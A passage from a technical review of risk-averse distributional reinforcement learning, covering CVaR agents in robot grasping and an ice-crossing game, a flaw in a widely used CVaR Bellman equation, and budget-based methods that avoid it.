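| with Wang (−0.75), risk-averse | 94.2% | 87.6% |

The best cautious agent succeeded 17.6 percentage points more often than QT-Opt on the real robots. Learning a distribution of returns, without any caution, accounted for 12 of those points. The other 5.6 are less certain to come from caution, because a gap of that size between two agents with 210 attempts each is only about 1.6 standard errors if the attempts were independent. CPW matched the neutral agent in simulation but was 6 points behind it on the robots, which also suggests that differences this large can arise by chance. The evidence for caution is stronger in simulation, where Pow reached 95.0% over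 five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, against 92.8% for the neutral agent.

Cautious agents readjusted the gripper or pushed objects into easier positions before grasping. The CVaR agent deliberately dropped objects it had gripped badly and tried again, which it did mostly with objects from the corners of the bin. Cautious agents often failed to attempt a grasp on paper cup sleeves, which are hard to grasp, because they kept looking for an ideal position. The risk-seeking agent hit the bin and the objects hard, and threw some objects out of the bin.

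Bodnar and colleagues also counted broken gripper fingers. The three cautious agents broke one finger between them, the three neutral ones (including QT-Opt) broke eight, and the risk-seeking agent broke four. The researchers regard this as a good sign for safety but say the sample is too small for statistical significance. The reward did not penalize breakage, so the cautious agents may have broken fewer fingers only as a side effect of grasping more carefully.

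Discounting could also explain the higher success rates. With γ at 0.9, a success delayed by two steps is worth 0.81 instead of 1. Suppose an immediate attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and an attempt after two steps of repositioning succeeds 95% of the time. Ignoring the small step penalty, the mean returns are 0.80 and 0.77, so a risk-neutral agent makes the immediate attempt. At α = 0.4 the CVaRs are 0.50 and 0.71, so a risk-averse agent repositions first. Its success rate is then higher partly because delay reduces the return but not the success rate. A designer might get much of the same effect from a risk-neutral agent by raising γ.

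More caution did not always improve performance. In simulation, CVaR at α = 0.25 ended at 93.3%, but its performance fluctuated during training because the agent tended to stop immediately, which carried no penalty.

Bodnar and colleagues also tested learning from fixed, recorded data in simulation. They found little or no benefit from distributional methods, although earlier Atari work had found large benefits. No method reached 90% success when trained on everything that a QT-Opt agent had recorded on its way to that rate. The agents did better with data from a scripted policy that succeeded only 46% of the time. None of them learned to grasp reasonably well with data from a nearly optimal policy that succeeded 89% of the time. The researchers concluded that recorded data must include varied experience. This is awkward for safety because a careful operator's records contain few of the failures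 an agent would need to estimate a lower tail.

### Does a higher score show risk avoidance?

Distributional agents score higher than DQN even when they choose actions by the mean return and ignore risk. Over 57 Atari games, C51 chose actions this way and had a median score of 178% of the human level, compared with 79% for DQN. QR-DQN, which also used the mean, reached 211%.

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) looked for the source of this advantage in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that when an agent stores its estimates in a table, many distributional methods produce the same means as ordinary ones, and therefore the same choices. On a 12 × 12 grid, one distributional version of Q-learning performed identically to the ordinary version. With neural networks, C51 generally did better than DQN on two small control tasks. Lyle and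 colleagues concluded that predicting a distribution mainly helps the early layers of the network to learn. But Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) found in *Revisiting Rainbow* that adding C51's method to DQN could lower performance, for example at a miniature version of the Atari game Freeway.

The learned spread is also an unreliable guide to danger. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) shows that an agent can learn a wide distribution in a deterministic environment because it has seen too little data. The spread shrinks with more experience. An agent that avoids low quantiles may therefore be avoiding unfamiliar actions rather than dangerous ones, though this could still be sensible.

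Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, compared the learned distributions with the real ones. He trained QR-DQN, C51 and IQN agents on miniature versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. He then looked for states where caution could change the decision because the agent's two best actions appeared to involve a trade-off, with neither better at every quantile. To find the real distributions, he played the game out 2,000 times per action from saved copies of each state.

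Most of the largest trade-offs did not exist. Of the 2% that QR-DQN ranked strongest, Prasad refuted 84% in Breakout, 84% in Seaquest and 66% in Asterix. He confirmed none in the 735 states he examined for that algorithm. When he shuffled the estimates at random among the states, 81% of the strongest trade-offs failed the test, compared with 79% for the agents' actual estimates. The size of the false trade-offs was unrelated to the agents' scores, so a high score did not indicate that an agent had estimated risk correctly. Following CVaR in the most suspicious-looking states sometimes helped and sometimes did significantly worse than chance.

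The same audit gave the opposite result in a corridor Prasad built as a control. At each of ten steps, the agent could take a guaranteed 0.5 or a fair gamble with the same mean, and the observation showed how large each gamble was. QR-DQN learned these risks well. Prasad confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs, and a CVaR rule picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. The method can therefore learn a risk that is common, visible and different between actions. The three games seem to have had few risks of that kind, although the networks still predicted some.

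A test of risk avoidance has to measure bad outcomes directly, because a score alone doesn't show whether an agent avoids them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses a different learning method, reports both the mean and the CVaR of test returns in a driving game. In *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) count collisions separately from return in a simulation of boats steering among obstacles and hidden currents. DQN had a much higher average return than neutral IQN (13.0 against −13.2), but it collided in more episodes (32.7% against 21.9%). Neutral IQN also ran out of time in 13% of episodes.

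When Zhang and colleagues lowered α as the boat approached an obstacle, IQN's collision rate dropped to 15.4%, while its average return hardly changed, at −12.2. This is closer to how a risk-avoiding agent should behave, although results varied widely between the five training runs. The boats measured the distance to obstacles with lasers, so they did not have to recognise danger in an image.

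## Deep CVaR Q-learning and its test on raw pixels

Unlike the boats, Stanko and Macek's deep CVaR Q-learning agent takes only images as input. An IQN agent learns quantiles and averages the low ones when it picks an action. Deep CVaR Q-learning instead estimates CVaR itself, at many risk levels at once, and aims to maximise the static CVaR of the whole episode. It is based on a planning method from 2015.

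### Planning with a risk level that changes

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) describes how to compute a cautious policy when all the transition probabilities are known. Its method adds the current risk level to the state, rather than a budget, and lets that level change during the episode.

Write x for the state, y for the current risk level, and C(x, y) for the best CVaR the agent can get from x at level y. With their costs turned into rewards, the equation is:

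C(x, y) = max over a of [ r + γ · min over ξ of Σ p(x′) · ξ(x′) · C(x′, y · ξ(x′)) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states x′, which have probabilities p(x′). The minimum is over the factors ξ(x′) chosen by the imaginary adversary from the dual form of CVaR, each of which can be at most 1/y here. Each factor also multiplies the agent's risk level once it reaches x′.

In Gagne and Dayan's two-decision example, the agent could keep to its plan only by raising α from 0.1 to 1 on reaching state B. The equation produces this change. State B has a probability of 0.1, and the adversary does the most damage by multiplying that by ten, which makes B certain. The equation also multiplies α by ten, raising it to 1, so the agent goes left as planned.

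The risk level can be any number between 0 and 1, so a computer can't store a value for each. Chow and colleagues stored values at 21 levels, packed more densely near 0, and interpolated between them. They interpolated the product y · C(x, y) rather than C, because for a discrete distribution the graph of that product is made of straight segments. They proved that the interpolation error shrinks as the levels get denser. They also claimed that the method finds the best policy, a claim that Hau and colleagues disproved in 2023.

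Their test used a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. The penalty was 1 for each move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the mission, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. At lower α, the planned routes were slightly longer and collisions were rarer. The calculation took about two hours. Each pass over the grid requires solving about 280,000 linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the adversary's best factors (3,312 free cells × four moves × 21 levels).

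### Recovering the returns from the CVaRs

Stanko and Macek replaced the linear programs with sorting. By definition, y · CVaR(y) is the integral of VaR from 0 to y, so its slope is VaR(y), the quantile function.

The whole return distribution can be recovered from CVaRs at enough levels, because the slope of y · CVaR(y) between two levels gives the return there. The ten equally likely returns used earlier begin −40, −10, 0, so y · CVaR(y) is −4, −5 and −5 at levels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Between 0.1 and 0.2 the slope is −1/0.1 = −10, which is the second return. Between 0.2 and 0.3 the slope is 0, which is the third return.

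Suppose an action leads to one of two cells with equal probability, and the computer stores CVaRs at levels 0.5 and 1. The first cell has CVaRs of 4 and 8. Multiplying each by its level gives 2 and 8, so the slopes are 4 and 12. The second cell has CVaRs of −10 and 0, which give slopes of −10 and 10. Mixing the two lists of slopes produces four equally likely returns: −10, 4, 10 and 12. Before the computer discounts these returns and adds the reward, the action's CVaR is −3 at level 0.5 and 4 at level 1. Each cell's list is already in order, so merging the lists takes time proportional to their total length.

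The sorted list also gives the new risk level for each next cell, which is the share of that cell's returns that fall in the worst fraction of the mixture. Here the worst half contains one of the two returns from each cell, so the level stays at 0.5 for both. If the second cell's returns were −10 and 3, both would be in the worst half, so its level would rise to 1 and the first cell's would fall to 0.

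A plain Python version finished in under 20 minutes on a 40 by 60 grid. The comparison with two hours is rough, since the grids and probably the computers differed. Stanko and Macek's proof that sorting gives the right factors assumes distributions with no jumps, gaps or limits, but the algorithm stores stepped distributions. They left a general proof to future work.

### Learning VaR and CVaR together

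Planning requires the transition probabilities. CVaR Q-learning does without them by learning from one observed transition at a time, as ordinary Q-learning does. For every state, action and level y, it keeps an estimate V of the VaR and an estimate C of the CVaR. Given a sampled return t and a learning rate η, it changes them as follows:

V ← V + η if t is above V, and V ← V + η · (1 − 1/y) otherwise

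C ← C + η · ( V + min(t − V, 0)/y − C )

The first rule works like quantile regression, so V settles at the quantile for level y. The second rule keeps a running average of Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression, with V as the target return. The agent needs V to estimate CVaR from a stream of samples because CVaR averages only the worst fraction of them, and V estimates where that fraction ends.

After each move, the agent carries out four steps:

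1. For each level, it finds the highest C among the actions available in the next state.
2. It takes the slopes of y · C, which gives a list of returns d₁, d₂ and so on.
3. It turns each one into a target, t = r + γd.
4. It applies both rules at every level to every target.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 and arrives in a cell with two actions. "Ahead" has CVaRs of 2 at level 0.5 and 8 at level 1, and "back" has 4 and 5. The highest values at the two levels are 4 and 8, so the slopes are 4 and 12, as in the first cell of the planning example. Without discounting, the targets are 3 and 11.

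Suppose the current estimates for the move at level 0.5 are V = 12 and C = 1, η is 0.1, and we average the changes over the two targets. Both targets, 3 and 11, are below 12, so V changes by 0.1 × (1 − 2) and becomes 11.9. For C, the expression gives 12 + 2 × (3 − 12) = −6 for the first target and 12 + 2 × (11 − 12) = 10 for the second. Their average is 2, and C moves a tenth of the way toward it, from 1 to 1.1.

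The correct CVaR at this level is 3, the lower of the two equally likely targets. The expression averaged only 2 because V was too high. With more updates, V falls below 11, and its upward and downward steps cancel. At V = 7, for example, the two results are −1 and 7, which average 3, so C converges to the correct value.

In the first step, the agent chose "back" for level 0.5 and "ahead" for level 1, so neither action alone produces the returns 4 and 12. This mixture is relevant to whether the algorithm finds the best static policy. Stanko and Macek had no proof that CVaR Q-learning converges. The known proof for the pair of rules covers only samples from a single continuous distribution.

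### The deep version

Deep CVaR Q-learning replaces the table with a DQN-style network that outputs a V and a C for each action and level. Five actions and 100 levels, the numbers in the published image-training code, make 1,000 outputs. The network learns by minimising the sum of two losses, each averaged over all pairs of a level yᵢ and a target tⱼ:

VaR loss = (tⱼ − Vᵢ) · (yᵢ − k), where k is 1 if tⱼ is at or below Vᵢ and 0 otherwise

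CVaR loss = ( Vᵢ + min(tⱼ − Vᵢ, 0)/yᵢ − Cᵢ )²

The VaR loss is the quantile regression loss from QR-DQN with y in place of τ. The CVaR loss is the squared difference between the estimate C and the expression whose average C should equal. A frozen target network supplies the next state's C values. It doesn't need to supply V, because the targets are computed only from C.

This design has an advantage over QR-DQN for rare accidents, because QR-DQN can miss a one-in-a-thousand accident completely. The lowest C here is the average of the worst 1% of returns, so such accidents make up a tenth of the returns in that average, if the agent has met them in training.

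This makes training unstable. With 100 levels, taking slopes means dividing by 0.01, so an error of 0.1 in one CVaR near y = 1 shifts an extracted return by 10. The division by y in the CVaR loss has a similar effect. If V at level 0.01 is still 100 when the agent first falls through the ice early in training and gets −50, C is 100 − 150/0.01 = −14,900. Stanko and Macek saw extreme values early in training, which they attributed to the random initial weights and the way the algorithm builds its targets. Limiting the size of each adjustment to the network (gradient clipping) helped. Clipping probably weakens the influence of rare, very bad outcomes more than that of ordinary ones, though nobody seems to have measured this here.

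### Carrying a threshold forward

Once the agent has its estimates, it still needs a rule for acting on them. Chow and colleagues' planner updates the risk level with the adversary's factors, which a Q-learning agent can't calculate without the transition probabilities. Stanko and Macek proposed to carry a threshold forward instead:

1. In the first state, choose the action with the highest CVaR at α, and set the threshold s to that action's VaR.
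2. After each reward r, replace s with (s − r)/γ.
3. Choose the action with the smallest average shortfall below s, and repeat from step 2.

The threshold is a budget in the sense used earlier. In the earlier example, an agent following the rule would gamble after a first payment of 0 and play safe after 30. The agent only has to remember one number while it acts, rather than learn a separate value for every possible budget.

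Stanko and Macek proved that if the return distributions come from a fixed policy, switching from that policy to this rule doesn't lower the CVaR, though the new policy may still fall short of the best one. The proof doesn't strictly apply to CVaR Q-learning, because the algorithm's estimates mix several policies and exist only at certain levels. Stanko and Macek therefore interpolated between those levels and called the result a heuristic.

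In Stanko and Macek's published code, only the gridworld agents carry a threshold. The deep agent restarts its risk calculation in every frame, choosing the action with the highest CVaR at a fixed α, much like a CVaR version of IQN. Lim and Malik (2022) objected to IQN's rule in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, but their objection doesn't transfer directly, because Deep CVaR Q-learning builds its training targets differently. Still, the deep agent lacks the memory that the static objective can require.

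### Tests on grids

The first experiments used a grid like the one in Chow and colleagues' work. The agent received a reward of −1 per step and −40 for hitting an obstacle, and each step had a 5% chance of an unintended move. In the code, the start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and obstacles are more common towards the bottom, so the shortest route is also the most dangerous. The planning algorithm produced different routes at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.

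For CVaR Q-learning, Stanko and Macek shrank the grid to 10 by 15 cells because an exploring agent rarely reached the distant goal. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes and learned a route for each of several α values. It took a random action half the time and otherwise chose the action with the highest mean return. With less randomness, it seldom left the best risk-neutral route and learned too little about the alternatives.

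They then ran the agent 10,000 times at α = 0.1 and plotted a histogram of its returns beside those of ordinary Q-learning. This is the paper's most direct measurement of how a learned policy's bad outcomes change, but the agent received its exact cell as input.

### Ice Lake

For the image test, Stanko and Macek built a small video game called Ice Lake. The agent has to cross a frozen lake to reach a goal, either directly over an area of weak ice or by going around it. It has five actions: left, right, up, down and doing nothing. Each push changes its velocity, so it slides and can't stop or turn immediately. The game updates 30 times a second.

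The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for falling through the ice, which ends the episode. Each second takes away 1 point, according to the paper. In the code, the ice has a 2% chance of breaking at each update that the agent spends in the weak area, so slower crossings are riskier. A crossing that lasts eight updates has the 15% chance of breaking the ice that the paper reports for the shortcut, and one that takes twice as long has a 28% chance.

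Leaving aside travel time and discounting, the shortcut returns −50 with probability 0.15 and 100 otherwise. For any α of at least 0.15, the worst fraction includes every accident, and successful crossings fill the rest:

CVaR(α) = ( 0.15 × (−50) + (α − 0.15) × 100 ) / α = 100 − 22.5/α

For α below 0.15, the worst fraction consists entirely of accidents and the CVaR is −50. A safe detour that loses d points to extra travel time has a CVaR of 100 − d. The detour therefore has the higher CVaR if d is less than 150 when α is below 0.15, or less than 22.5/α when α is larger.

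| α | CVaR of the shortcut | Detour wins if it costs less than | Extra time at 1 point a second | Extra time at 40 points a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 s | 0.6 s |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 45 s | 1.1 s |
| 0.3 | 25 | 75 | 75 s | 1.9 s |
| 0.15 | −50 | 150 | 150 s | 3.8 s |

The last column is there because the published code subtracts 40/30 of a point at each update, or 40 points a second instead of 1. At 1 point a second and without discounting, the shortcut would be the best risk-neutral route, as Stanko and Macek intended, only if the detour took at least 22.5 seconds longer. But the code ends every episode after 500 updates, or about 17 seconds. At 40 points a second, the shortcut is the better risk-neutral route even if the detour takes only 0.6 seconds longer.

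Discounting also favours the shortcut. The code for the image-based agent uses a γ of 0.99 per update, so a delay of one second reduces the value of the 100 points to 74. Even without a time penalty, the risk-neutral agent would prefer the shortcut once the detour took about 25 updates (less than a second) longer. Anyone repeating the experiment would therefore need the code's time penalty and discount factor, because the stated rewards alone don't determine which route is best for each α.

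With a time penalty of 40 points a second, an agent should take a detour that is one second longer at any α below about 0.56. So Ice Lake requires only moderate caution, and the danger is common enough for an exploring agent to meet it many times. The agent also has little past luck to remember, because the time penalty is constant and the only bad surprise ends the episode. The missing threshold may therefore not have made much difference here.

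### Training the two agents

Stanko and Macek trained two versions of the agent. The simpler one received its position and velocity as four numbers and had a single layer of 64 units. The other received images and used the three convolutional layers of the 2015 DQN, followed by a layer of 256 units instead of 512 to save computing time. In the code, its input is a stack of four consecutive frames spanning a tenth of a second. The image version trained for ten million updates, equivalent to about 93 hours of play.

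Exploration was the main difficulty, because the agent has to learn a policy for every α, while an ordinary agent needs only one good policy. In early runs at α = 1, the agent quickly found the best risk-neutral route and then abandoned the others. Stanko and Macek therefore kept the proportion of random actions, ε, at 0.3, compared with 0.1 in the 2013 DQN, and drew a new α between 0 and 1 for each episode. The agent then experienced the shortcut in episodes with a high α and the detour in those with a low α. After training, a user can choose α without training another network.

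They also compared separate networks for V and C with a single network that splits only at its last layer. Performance did not differ significantly, so they kept the single network, which was faster.

The code selects the final network by its mean return, which works against the aim of the method. During training, it saves a copy of the network whenever the average return over the latest 100 episodes reaches a new high, and it restores the best copy at the end. That average mixes episodes with many different values of α, and the code doesn't check whether the cautious policies do well in their worst episodes.

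### What the agent learned from pixels

Stanko and Macek reported that both versions learned the direct route, which is best on average, and a cautious route around the weak ice. Their claim about raw pixels rests on this result, which shows that one network trained on images can represent both policies and switch between them when the user changes α. An agent that had only learned to avoid weak ice could not switch to the direct route.

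The paper refers readers to videos for evidence. It does not report how often the image-based agent broke the ice, the CVaR of its returns, which α produced the detour, or how many training runs succeeded. Such figures would have been easy to collect. Even 20 episodes would have been informative, because an agent that took the shortcut every time would have only a 4% chance of surviving them all. The published code includes a script that plays 1,000 episodes of an Atari game and prints the CVaR at 20 risk levels, but it has no such script for Ice Lake. Stanko and Macek also did not run QR-DQN or IQN on the lake, so it is unclear whether a simpler cautious agent would have found the same detour.

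They didn't test the agent on a lake it had not trained on, either. The code puts the start, the goal and the weak ice in the same places in every episode. The authors describe their experiments as mostly "toy problems" that demonstrate basic functionality, and say they would like to try the method in finance and robotics.

Because the layout is fixed, the image test also can't show whether the agent learned to recognize the weak ice by sight. The simpler agent learned the detour even though its four input numbers contained nothing about the ice, because it could associate bad returns with a region of the lake. The image-based agent could have done the same by locating itself in the picture and ignoring the blue area. An agent that avoids the blue area would take the same route as one that avoids that region of the lake, unless the weak ice were moved.

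## Whether these algorithms optimise the risk they name

Deep CVaR Q-learning is built on an equation that Chow and colleagues published in 2015. They claimed to prove that it finds the policy with the best static CVaR, but in 2023 Hau and colleagues showed that the proof contains a false step and that the equation can select the wrong policy. Hau and colleagues say the error affects several algorithms, including Stanko and Macek's, the Bayesian planner of Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, and a motion planner for automated cars.

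### The step that fails

The argument for the equation runs as follows:

1. The CVaR of a policy is the lowest average return that an imaginary adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α.
2. The adversary can work one step at a time, changing the odds of the next states and giving each next state a new risk level to match.
3. The best policy is the one whose lowest average is highest.
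4. The agent can find this policy by choosing, in every state and at every risk level, the action with the highest CVaR from there on.

The first three statements are true. The fourth quietly replaces one problem with another. It turns

max over policies of ( min over odds of the average return )

into

min over odds of ( max over policies of the average return ).

In the upper line, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst odds for it. In the lower line, the adversary commits to the odds and the agent replies with the best policy against them. The order matters, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where whoever shows a hand second can always win. The agent never does worse by replying than by committing, so the lower line is never smaller than the upper one. Chow and colleagues assumed the two are equal.

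Hau and colleagues refute this with a small counterexample at α = 0.5. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it has no choice and gets 10.

If the agent gambles, the worst half of its returns consists of the −50s, which have a total probability of 0.2, and enough 10s to fill the remaining 0.3. Their average, the CVaR, is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. Choosing at random between the two actions doesn't help, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

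The equation gives a value of 4, although no policy achieves more than 0. Suppose the adversary puts weight w on the first state. With these numbers, w can be anything from 0 to 1, and the risk level in the first state also equals w. If the adversary put all the weight there, the risk level would rise to 1, where CVaR is the plain mean. The agent would then gamble, because the gamble's mean is 40, and this is a poor outcome for the adversary. At w = 0.6, the gamble's CVaR is (0.4 × −50 + 0.2 × 100)/0.6 = 0, the same as the safe action's, and the overall average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Every other weight leaves the agent with more than 4.

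The extra 4 points come from a reply that the agent can't make, because in a real episode nobody tells it the odds beforehand. It has to settle on one way of acting in the first state. If it settles on the certain 0, every bad episode passes through that state and the worst half averages 0.

The same error occurs when CVaR Q-learning takes the highest CVaR at each level separately. In the first state, the safe action has the highest CVaR below level 0.6 and the gamble has the highest above it. Stanko and Macek's method multiplies these CVaRs by their levels and takes the slopes, which gives a return of 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. Neither action has this distribution of returns, which includes some of the gamble's winnings but none of its losses. When it is mixed with the 10s from the second state, the worst half of the mixture averages 4, the same wrong answer that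 the equation gives.

### Why a finer grid doesn't help

Both algorithms store values at a limited number of risk levels. Refining this grid removes the interpolation error but not the error from exchanging max and min, which remains even when the risk level varies continuously. In this example, a grid with only the levels 0.5 and 1 gives a CVaR of 5. Any grid that includes 0.6 gives 4, and further levels don't lower it.

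The equation does hold for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the running risk level. Evaluation doesn't require moving a maximum, so it relies only on the valid part of the argument. Hau and colleagues give a short independent proof of this. They suspect the error went unnoticed for years because anyone who checked the decomposition on a given policy would have found it correct.

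They also show that the exchange is valid for VaR, because its step-by-step formula has a maximum over risk levels where the CVaR formula has a minimum, and the order of two maxima doesn't affect the result. A designer could therefore plan for the best VaR with running risk levels, but this would do little to prevent disasters because VaR ignores how bad the returns below it are.

### One risk level, three best actions

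In the example above, the equation rates both actions equally at the level it reaches, so a lucky tie-break would still produce the best policy. A second example from Hau and colleagues removes the luck. The episode again starts in one of two equally likely states, and the second now returns 200. In the first, the agent has three actions:

- a safe action that returns 0;
- a small gamble that returns −100 or 400 with equal probability;
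- a large gamble that returns −600 with probability ¼ and 600 with probability ¾.

At α = 0.5, the small gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50, while the other two actions each have a CVaR of 0. But the equation never selects the small gamble at any risk level. In the first state alone, the safe action has a higher CVaR than the small gamble at levels up to 0.5, and the large gamble has a higher one from 0.5 upwards. The equation therefore selects one of those two actions and gives its CVaR as 100, when the actual value is 0. Raising the stakes of the large gamble can make the loss arbitrarily large, and with suitable numbers the error occurs at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

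The underlying cause, according to Godbout and Durand, is that no level in the first state fits both the action the agent takes there and the worst half of its returns. The policy that the equation produces takes the safe action at levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble above. An agent that starts at α = 0.5 still has a level of 0.5 when it reaches the first state, so it takes the safe 0. The worst half of its returns then consists of all the episodes that pass through this state, and the level there has to be 1 to describe that half. At level 1, however, the policy would take the large gamble, which would change the worst half.

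Their theorem turns this conflict into an exact test. The equation gives the true CVaR of a policy if, and only if, one can assign a risk level to every possible history so that three conditions hold together:

- the final levels pick out the worst fraction of returns;
- the levels balance at every step, which means that the average level over the next states equals the current level;
- at its assigned level, the policy takes the action that it takes in reality.

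When no such assignment exists, the reported CVaR is always too high, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

For some policies, the reported CVaR matches the real one. Godbout and Durand give an example for the same problem, a policy that takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the safe action below 0.5. Its reported and real CVaR are both 50. The algorithm doesn't choose it because another policy has a reported value of 100. When some of the estimates are inflated, choosing the highest tends to select an inflated one.

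The three-action problem shows that, in general, a single computation cannot serve every α. Running risk levels were attractive because they seemed to make this possible. The table gives the CVaR of each action at three starting values of α.

| Starting α | Safe | Small gamble | Large gamble | Best action | Risk level in the first state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 | Safe | 0.5 |
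| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | Small gamble | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 100 | 133 | Large gamble | 0.5 |

The last column gives the share of the first state's outcomes that fall in the worst fraction when the agent takes the best action. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of episodes consists of half the zeros. At α = 0.5, the worst half includes the −100s but not the 400s. At α = 0.75, the worst three quarters include the −600s and a third of the 600s. The share is one half each time, so a policy whose only inputs are the state and the running risk level gets the same input in all three cases, but would need to choose three different actions. Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each α they care about.

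### Restarting the calculation at every step

Lim and Malik (2022) describe a different fault, which affects agents such as IQN that choose actions by CVaR at a fixed α and don't carry a risk level or budget from one step to the next. These agents also use this rule to choose the next action in the training target, and the policy they learn can end up optimal for neither static CVaR nor nested CVaR.

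Two earlier problems show how it can miss both. In the first, the agent receives 0 or 30, then chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble on −10 or 24. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the gamble is −10, so an agent that considers only future payments always takes the 5. Its static CVaR is 5, while an agent that also takes the first payment into account achieves 7.

For the nested measure, suppose the agent can either take a certain 3 or play the fair slot machine twice. The total from two plays is 0, 10 or 20, and its worst half averages 5. The agent gets this figure from the learned distribution and plays, because 5 is more than 3. The nested CVaR of two plays is 0, so an agent that optimised the nested measure would take the 3. The rule is therefore too bold for the nested objective in this problem and too cautious for the static objective in the other.

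Lim and Malik's remedy is to keep the distributional network and add a threshold for the return. The agent takes the action whose return falls short of the threshold by the least on average, much as in Stanko and Macek's method, and the training target uses the same rule. Lim and Malik reported better CVaR policies on synthetic problems and in option trading with real price data.

### Why a budget avoids the false step

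The budget, which goes back to Bäuerle and Ott, relies on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula rather than on the adversary:

best CVaR = max over s of ( s + (1/α) · max over policies of E[min(Z − s, 0)] )

Here s is the target return and Z is the return of the episode. The formula contains two maxima and no minimum, so the order in which they are taken makes no difference. For a fixed target, the inner problem is to minimise an average shortfall, which can be solved with an ordinary Bellman equation once the budget is part of the state. Hau and colleagues state that their refutation does not apply to methods of this kind.

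In the three-action problem, the best targets for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0, 200 and 600. These are the average shortfalls in the first state:

| Budget | Safe | Small gamble | Large gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 200 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| 600 | 600 | 450 | 300 |

The safe action has the smallest shortfall in the first row, the small gamble in the second and the large gamble in the third, and each is the right choice for its row. All three cases have a risk level of 0.5 but different budgets, so one table of values can store all three answers.

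Godbout and Durand's impossibility result covers policies that see the state and the running risk level. It does not contradict Muni and colleagues, who compute the best policies for all values of α in one run, because their policies use the state and the budget. Their method uses α only after training, when it searches for the starting budget that suits the chosen α. Budget methods are limited to one α at a time, as Godbout and Durand describe them, only if the computation covers a single starting budget.

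### Making the budget learnable

Researchers were originally drawn to risk levels because the budget has practical drawbacks. It can be any number, and dividing it by γ at each step makes it grow, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1.

The original method also gives the agent no feedback until the episode ends, because the shortfall is not known before then. Muni and colleagues point to a worse consequence. The Bellman equation for the shortfall has no reward term, so a table of zeros satisfies it. Q-learning usually starts from such a table and would therefore learn nothing. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence guarantee holds only for starting values of a particular shape, and it is unclear how to keep a neural network within that shape.

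Muni and colleagues replace the missing reward with the amount of shortfall that each step removes. With b for the current budget and r for the ordinary reward, the new reward is:

max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

Suppose the target is 24 and there is no discounting. If the agent first gains 30 points, it removes the whole shortfall and gets a new reward of 24. The budget is now −6, so the agent is 6 points ahead. If it then loses 10 points in a gamble, it is 4 short and gets a new reward of −4. The new rewards total 20, which is the starting shortfall of 24 minus the final shortfall of 4. They always add up this way, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets a signal at every step.

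With this change, the values stay within a fixed range, and the budget can be restricted to the same range without loss. Applying the equation repeatedly converges from any bounded starting values. Muni and colleagues also prove that their Q-learning algorithm converges to the equation's solution on a grid of budgets, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. Each observed transition updates the values for all budgets at once, because the next budget can be calculated from the current one.

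A finer grid helps here. If neighbouring budgets are Δ apart, the CVaR of the resulting policy is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the best. This bound can be loose. With γ = 0.95 and returns from −200 to 200 divided into 5,000 intervals, Δ is 0.08 and the bound is about 1.5 at α = 1 but about 30 at α = 0.05. Halving Δ halves both bounds, whereas no number of risk levels would reduce the 4 in the first counterexample to 0.

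The experiment used a gridworld in which a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. Muni and colleagues trained the Q-learning agent ten times with 5,000 budget values, then ran 10,000 episodes for each α. As α decreased, the robot entered fewer craters and the bad tail of its returns shrank. Its results closely matched those of a planner that knew the transition probabilities, except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a short corridor to a longer detour. The agent stored its values in a table and received its grid cell as input, so the experiment did not test learning from images.

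### A budget beside the image

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, built a deep agent that does use a budget. They call the budget the stock and the agent DηN, pronounced "din". It combines QR-DQN with the stock as part of the state. The stock c starts at a chosen value and follows the rule

c′ = (c + r)/γ

so it is the budget with its sign reversed. It gives the network the running total that four stacked frames may not show.

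DηN chooses the action that maximises the average of a function of the stock plus the remaining return. The designer picks the function. For CVaR, it is min(c + Z, 0), where c is the stock, Z is the remaining return, and the stock starts at minus the target. Other functions make the agent aim for a particular return or seek risk. Ávila Pires and colleagues identify which objectives this approach can optimise, including some that no ordinary Bellman equation can handle even when the stock is added to the state.

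DηN learned effectively under several objectives in gridworlds. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent achieved a range of final scores, with the starting stock setting the target.

The Pong result shows that a network can combine a realistic game image with a running total and change its behaviour in response, as a static CVaR agent must. The aim was to hit a chosen score rather than to improve the worst games, so the result does not test risk avoidance. Still, DηN is the only repair discussed here that has been tested on images at all, unlike Lim and Malik's agent and the tabular algorithm of Muni and colleagues.

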